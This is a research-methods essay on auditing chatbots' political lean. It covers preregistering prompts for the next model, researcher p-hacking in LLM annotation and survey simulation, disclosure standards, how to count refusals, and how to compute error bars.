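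Auditors have good reason to try prompts before registering a plan, since they need to know whether the models will answer at all. The plan should describe these trials and their results, though readers still have to trust that the auditor has reported all of them.

### Registering for the next model

In June 2026, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah proposed a way round this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. The researcher registers the plan for a model that isn't out yet:

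1. Settle the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Register them, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered plan on that model.

The rule for selecting models has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a new release qualifies. It might list model families, set a maximum price and a maximum rate of invalid answers, and specify what happens if a developer launches a new family or drops an old one.

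Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or an AI. Chatbots weren't yet widely available, so every "AI" label was presumably wrong. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Across the full data set, the second day had fewer calories half the time.

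Thomas and colleagues gave twenty models each task in up to 11 ways, some with leading language. They counted a result as a successful hack if at least 3% of the reviews were classified as AI-written, or if the second day scored lower in at least 53% of the pairs. The same prompt and settings did not produce a false result on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%).

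These rates look less impressive next to how often false results occurred overall, which a reader can count from the published scores:

| Task | False results among all usable combinations | False results on the next model after a hack |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 of 197 (12%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| Food diaries | 44 of 184 (24%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

In the diary task, a hack on one model barely raised the chance of a false result on the next. Most of those hacks were probably luck. A model guessing at random would get at least 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, and only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%, the threshold Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. Any fresh data would have removed most of them. In the review task, a hack roughly doubled the chance of a false result on the next model, which suggests that some prompts produce false results across models. Six cases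 are very few, but such prompts should worry political auditors, who can reduce the role of luck by making thousands of calls.

The researchers also followed their own advice and registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before xAI's Grok 4.20 came out. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, GPT-5.4, failed on Grok. But the registration didn't list GPT-5.4 among the pilot models. With GPT-5.3 Chat, the last model it did list, the result would have been five out of five. The conclusion is the same either way, but even this registered study left the choice of previous model open.

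A researcher can try to beat the protocol by registering the configuration that has been most hackable so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks in that case, and at least 50% in analyses of one company's models at a time. It didn't noticeably reduce the chance of detecting a real effect. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

Waiting for new models without registering a plan wouldn't give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations, and a researcher who was free to search would probably have found one. A researcher could also register many plans privately and publish only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that registries discourage this, because AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and OSF makes plans public after an embargo.

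### If the new model has different politics

When a new model labels the same peer reviews, a different result must come from its labelling. In a political audit, the auditor is measuring the model itself, and its developer may have changed its lean. A registered prompt could therefore give a different score on a new model either because the first result was an artifact or because the new model really is different.

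Registering several prompts and running all of them on both models helps to separate these explanations. Suppose an auditor has chosen a prompt that makes the old model look unusually left-wing (all the numbers are invented, and negative means left):

| | Old model | New model, case 1 | New model, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen prompt | −20 | −6 | −8 |
| Average of the other registered prompts | −8 | −5 | +4 |
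| Extra push from the chosen prompt | 12 left | 1 left | 12 left |

The chosen prompt gives similar scores in both cases. In case 1, its extra effect on the score has almost vanished, so the −20 was mostly a quirk of one prompt on one model. In case 2, the prompt distorts the score as much as before, and the model has moved 12 points to the right. These inferences could be wrong, since a new model may also respond differently to particular prompts for real reasons.

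Preregistering a test before a model is released is better suited to general claims, such as that chatbots from the large developers lean left, than to claims about a particular product. For example, a school deciding whether to keep its current chatbot learns little from a test of the next one. Preregistration of this kind also offers little protection when developers audit themselves, because a company can query its next model long before the public can.

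### Wrong conclusions from text annotation

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much this flexibility matters in text annotation, in which a language model labels texts and a researcher analyses the labels. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from 21 published data sets with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

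The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. These figures average the rate of false positives with the rate at which the models' labels hid or reversed a real effect. GPT-4o produced false positives in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed no significant difference. Some of these may be real differences that the human labels narrowly missed, but 26% is far above the conventional 5%.

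A researcher who searched through combinations of model and prompt could get wrong results much more often. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one combination produced a false positive, and for 68.3% of the real effects, at least one reversed the direction. With around a hundred combinations to choose from, finding a false positive is unsurprising. The 26% figure is more worrying because it applies to researchers who try only one.

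An audit that uses an AI grader is a text annotation study, so these findings apply to it fairly directly. Comparing how far left two chatbots' answers are is much like comparing two parties' manifestos. Classifying ideology was among the riskiest tasks, and some models led to wrong conclusions on it over 65% of the time. The exact rates are probably different for today's graders, because the models tested were older and larger models did better. Forced-choice audits need no grader, so they avoid this problem, but not the others.

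Even an accurate grader can lead to wrong conclusions, as happened 16% of the time on one task with an accuracy score (F1) of 96%. Baumann and colleagues found that human labels gave better protection. Using just 100 of them, without any AI labels, kept false positives to around 10%, although such a small sample misses many real differences. Political auditors could have people label a random sample of each chatbot's answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them, then check whether the grader's mistakes favour one side.

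### Simulated survey respondents

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, studied the practice of asking a model to answer as particular people would. In the first of two studies, the models simulated 85 real participants who had answered questions about racial preference and belief in a just world. The participants' own scores on the two measures had a correlation of 0.26. Cummins tried 252 combinations of model, settings, personal details and questionnaire layout, and the simulated correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

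The second study repeated part of a well-known simulation of American voters with 66 configurations. The original simulation had reproduced the pattern of associations in the human data with a correlation of 0.72. Among the 53 configurations that gave usable results, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. The best configuration used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5, but similar settings had done rather badly in the first study. Researchers therefore can't find one good configuration and use it in every study.

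This evidence applies most directly to audits that compare a model with imaginary partisans, as Motoki and colleagues did in 2023. It is less relevant to audits of a model's default answers, which have no human benchmark. In those audits, a wide range of scores shows that the choices matter but not which one is right.

Cummins also chose the configuration on half of the data and tested it on the other half. In the first study, the chosen configuration missed the human correlation by 0.003 on the half used to choose it and by 0.381 on the other. In the larger second study, its result fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. An auditor could likewise choose a prompt using half of the questions and report results only for the other half. This would expose a prompt that happened to suit the first half, but not one that pushes every answer to the left.

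### Prompt-hacking

In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) describe prompt-hacking as a researcher adjusting a prompt until the model gives the desired output. They also coin "PARKing" (Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes) for changing the prompt until the results fit an existing hypothesis.

Their article is an opinion piece without an experiment, and its main advice, "just don't do it", is about using language models to analyse data. Auditors can't follow that advice because they have to prompt the chatbot they are auditing, but they can register their prompts and record how they developed them, including later changes, as the article also advises. This record would help readers tell whether an auditor reworded a prompt because the model wouldn't answer or because its answers were too moderate.

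### What an audit should publish

Each of these items lets readers check for a problem that has affected real audits:

| What to publish | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and dates of testing | Developers change models under the same name, which may explain the conflicting answer rates for GPT-4. |
| Full prompts, including the system prompt | A stray instruction can change the task, as the word "essay" may have done in the Washington Post's test. |
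| Temperature and other settings | At temperature zero, a near coin-flip looks like a firm opinion. |
| Every specification run, including abandoned ones | Readers can't judge a selected result without knowing the alternatives. |
| All items | Readers can spot loaded or fringe questions only if they can see them. |
| Scoring rule, with any grader's instructions | The same 95 answers from GPT-5.5 were 15.8% left-leaning under one rule and 72.6% under another. |
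| Raw answers | Others can score them again, even after the developer withdraws the model. |

Evaluators of AI models rarely publish this much. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 reported results from tests of all kinds. At least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported the same test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers supplied none.

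Checklists may help, and *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, July 2026) is one written for behavioural scientists. But Thomas and colleagues object that checklists have limited effect because they rely on self-reporting. That is a good reason to require researchers to publish the models' raw answers, which anyone can check.

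When an AI grader scores the answers, the auditor should also keep the grader's labels. Running a grader again may produce different labels, as Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) point out in their paper on *Transect*, a tool for analysing records of AI agents' work. With the stored labels, an outsider can at least check how the auditor got from the labels to the headline result.

### Counting refusals

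Suppose a model receives 100 political questions, gives 30 left-leaning answers and 10 right-leaning ones, and declines the other 60. The left-leaning share is 75% of the questions it answered but 30% of all the questions it received.

Both figures are correct, but an auditor who reports only one can make the model look strongly partisan or fairly reticent. Reporting all three counts takes one line and lets readers calculate either figure.

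The 75% is also a poor estimate of the left-leaning share the model would have if it answered every question. That share could be anywhere from 30%, if all 60 missing answers leaned right, to 90%, if they all leaned left.

The preregistered plan should define what counts as a refusal. One-sided answers that come with a disclaimer, like some that Röttger and colleagues collected, need their own category. Auditors should also report refusals separately for questions that invite a left-wing answer and questions that invite a right-wing one, since uneven refusals can hide a lean.

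Dropping refusals can also change which models an audit covers. Thomas and colleagues retried each invalid answer once, excluded it if the retry also failed, and excluded a model's results if more than half of its answers were invalid. This rule excluded Gemini 3 Pro Preview from both tasks. The rule is sensible when the model is only a tool for labelling texts, but in a political audit it could exclude the most cautious model. Cummins treats refusals as part of how a configuration performs, which suits audits better.

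### Error bars and repeated questions

In the Washington Post's test, GPT-5.5 gave 24 left-only answers to 30 questions, or 80%. If these questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the true share for the pool could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of questions, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 30, the interval runs from about 63% to 90%.

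The more common formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unreliable in small tests. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals performed well. The common formula fails when a model scores 0% or 100%, because its interval then has no width. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 gave no left-only answers to the 19 mainstream questions in the rerun of the Post's test. The common formula gives a margin of error of zero for that result, but the Wilson interval reaches 17%.

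Asking each question five times doesn't turn 30 questions into 150. The repeats show how much the model varies on those questions, but they reveal nothing about the questions the auditor didn't ask. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of error. If *n* independent questions get *K* answers each, then

Var(average score) = [Var(*x*) + E(σ²)/*K*] / *n*

Var(*x*) is how much the model's expected score differs between questions, and E(σ²) is how much its answers to the same question vary, averaged over the questions. More repeats shrink only the second term. Applied to a share of 80%, where the two terms add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the formula gives these standard errors:

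| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 30 questions, asked once | 7.3 points |
| 30 questions, asked five times, answers never vary | 7.3 points |
| 30 questions, asked five times, half of the variance is between repeats | 5.7 points |
| 150 independent questions, asked once | 3.3 points |

An auditor who treats the 150 answers as independent would report a standard error of 3.3 points in every case, which could be about half the true value. Averaging the answers to each question first, then calculating the standard error from the 30 averages, corrects this. Paraphrases and translations of one question should be averaged together in the same way. In one reading test where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

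To compare two models, the auditor should take the difference between their scores on each question. If each model's score has a standard error of 7.3 points, treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 10.3 points for the gap between them. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the correct standard error is 7.3 points, so the audit can detect a smaller gap with the same number of questions.

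This assumes that the 30 questions represent a larger pool, but auditors usually pick them by hand, and no formula corrects for a slanted selection. If a reader only wants to know how the model answers these 30 questions, the first term drops out and repeats become very effective at reducing the error. The US standards agency NIST warns in *New Report* that analyses of AI tests often conflate different notions of performance like these, so auditors should state which one their error bars describe.

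### Costs and objections

Detailed plans take work and are rarely carried out unchanged. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered study of how evaluation settings affect rankings, needed 147 logged amendments, and its researchers stopped and redid four faulty launches. Readers need such a log to know that the plan changed, but few will go through 147 amendments, so the auditor can help by listing separately the changes made after seeing any results.

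A preregistered plan can also commit an auditor to a bad test. If a registered question turns out to be loaded, the auditor can report the registered result first, then the result without that question, labelled as a later change. Registering a multiverse analysis reduces the problem because the result no longer depends on one choice made in advance.

Auditors can't always publish everything. Answers from real accounts, such as those the Princeton researchers collected before the 2026 midterms, may contain personal information. In that case, auditors can publish the prompts, the scores and a redacted sample, and let other researchers see the rest under supervision.

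The hardest objection is that developers can train their models to do well on a fixed public test. The next-model method could make this worse, because developers can read the questions in a public plan before the test. An auditor can instead register a digital fingerprint of the question file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and publish the questions after the test. NIST has taken a similar approach with a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, as PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

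However, a hidden question set is most trustworthy the first time it is used, because testing a commercial chatbot sends the questions through the developer's computers. Using new questions in each audit avoids this problem but makes it harder to tell whether a model's lean has changed since the last audit. Auditors who want to track models over time could reuse some questions, replace the rest, and report results for the two groups separately. If a new model looks much more neutral on the old questions than on the new ones, its developer may have trained it for the test.
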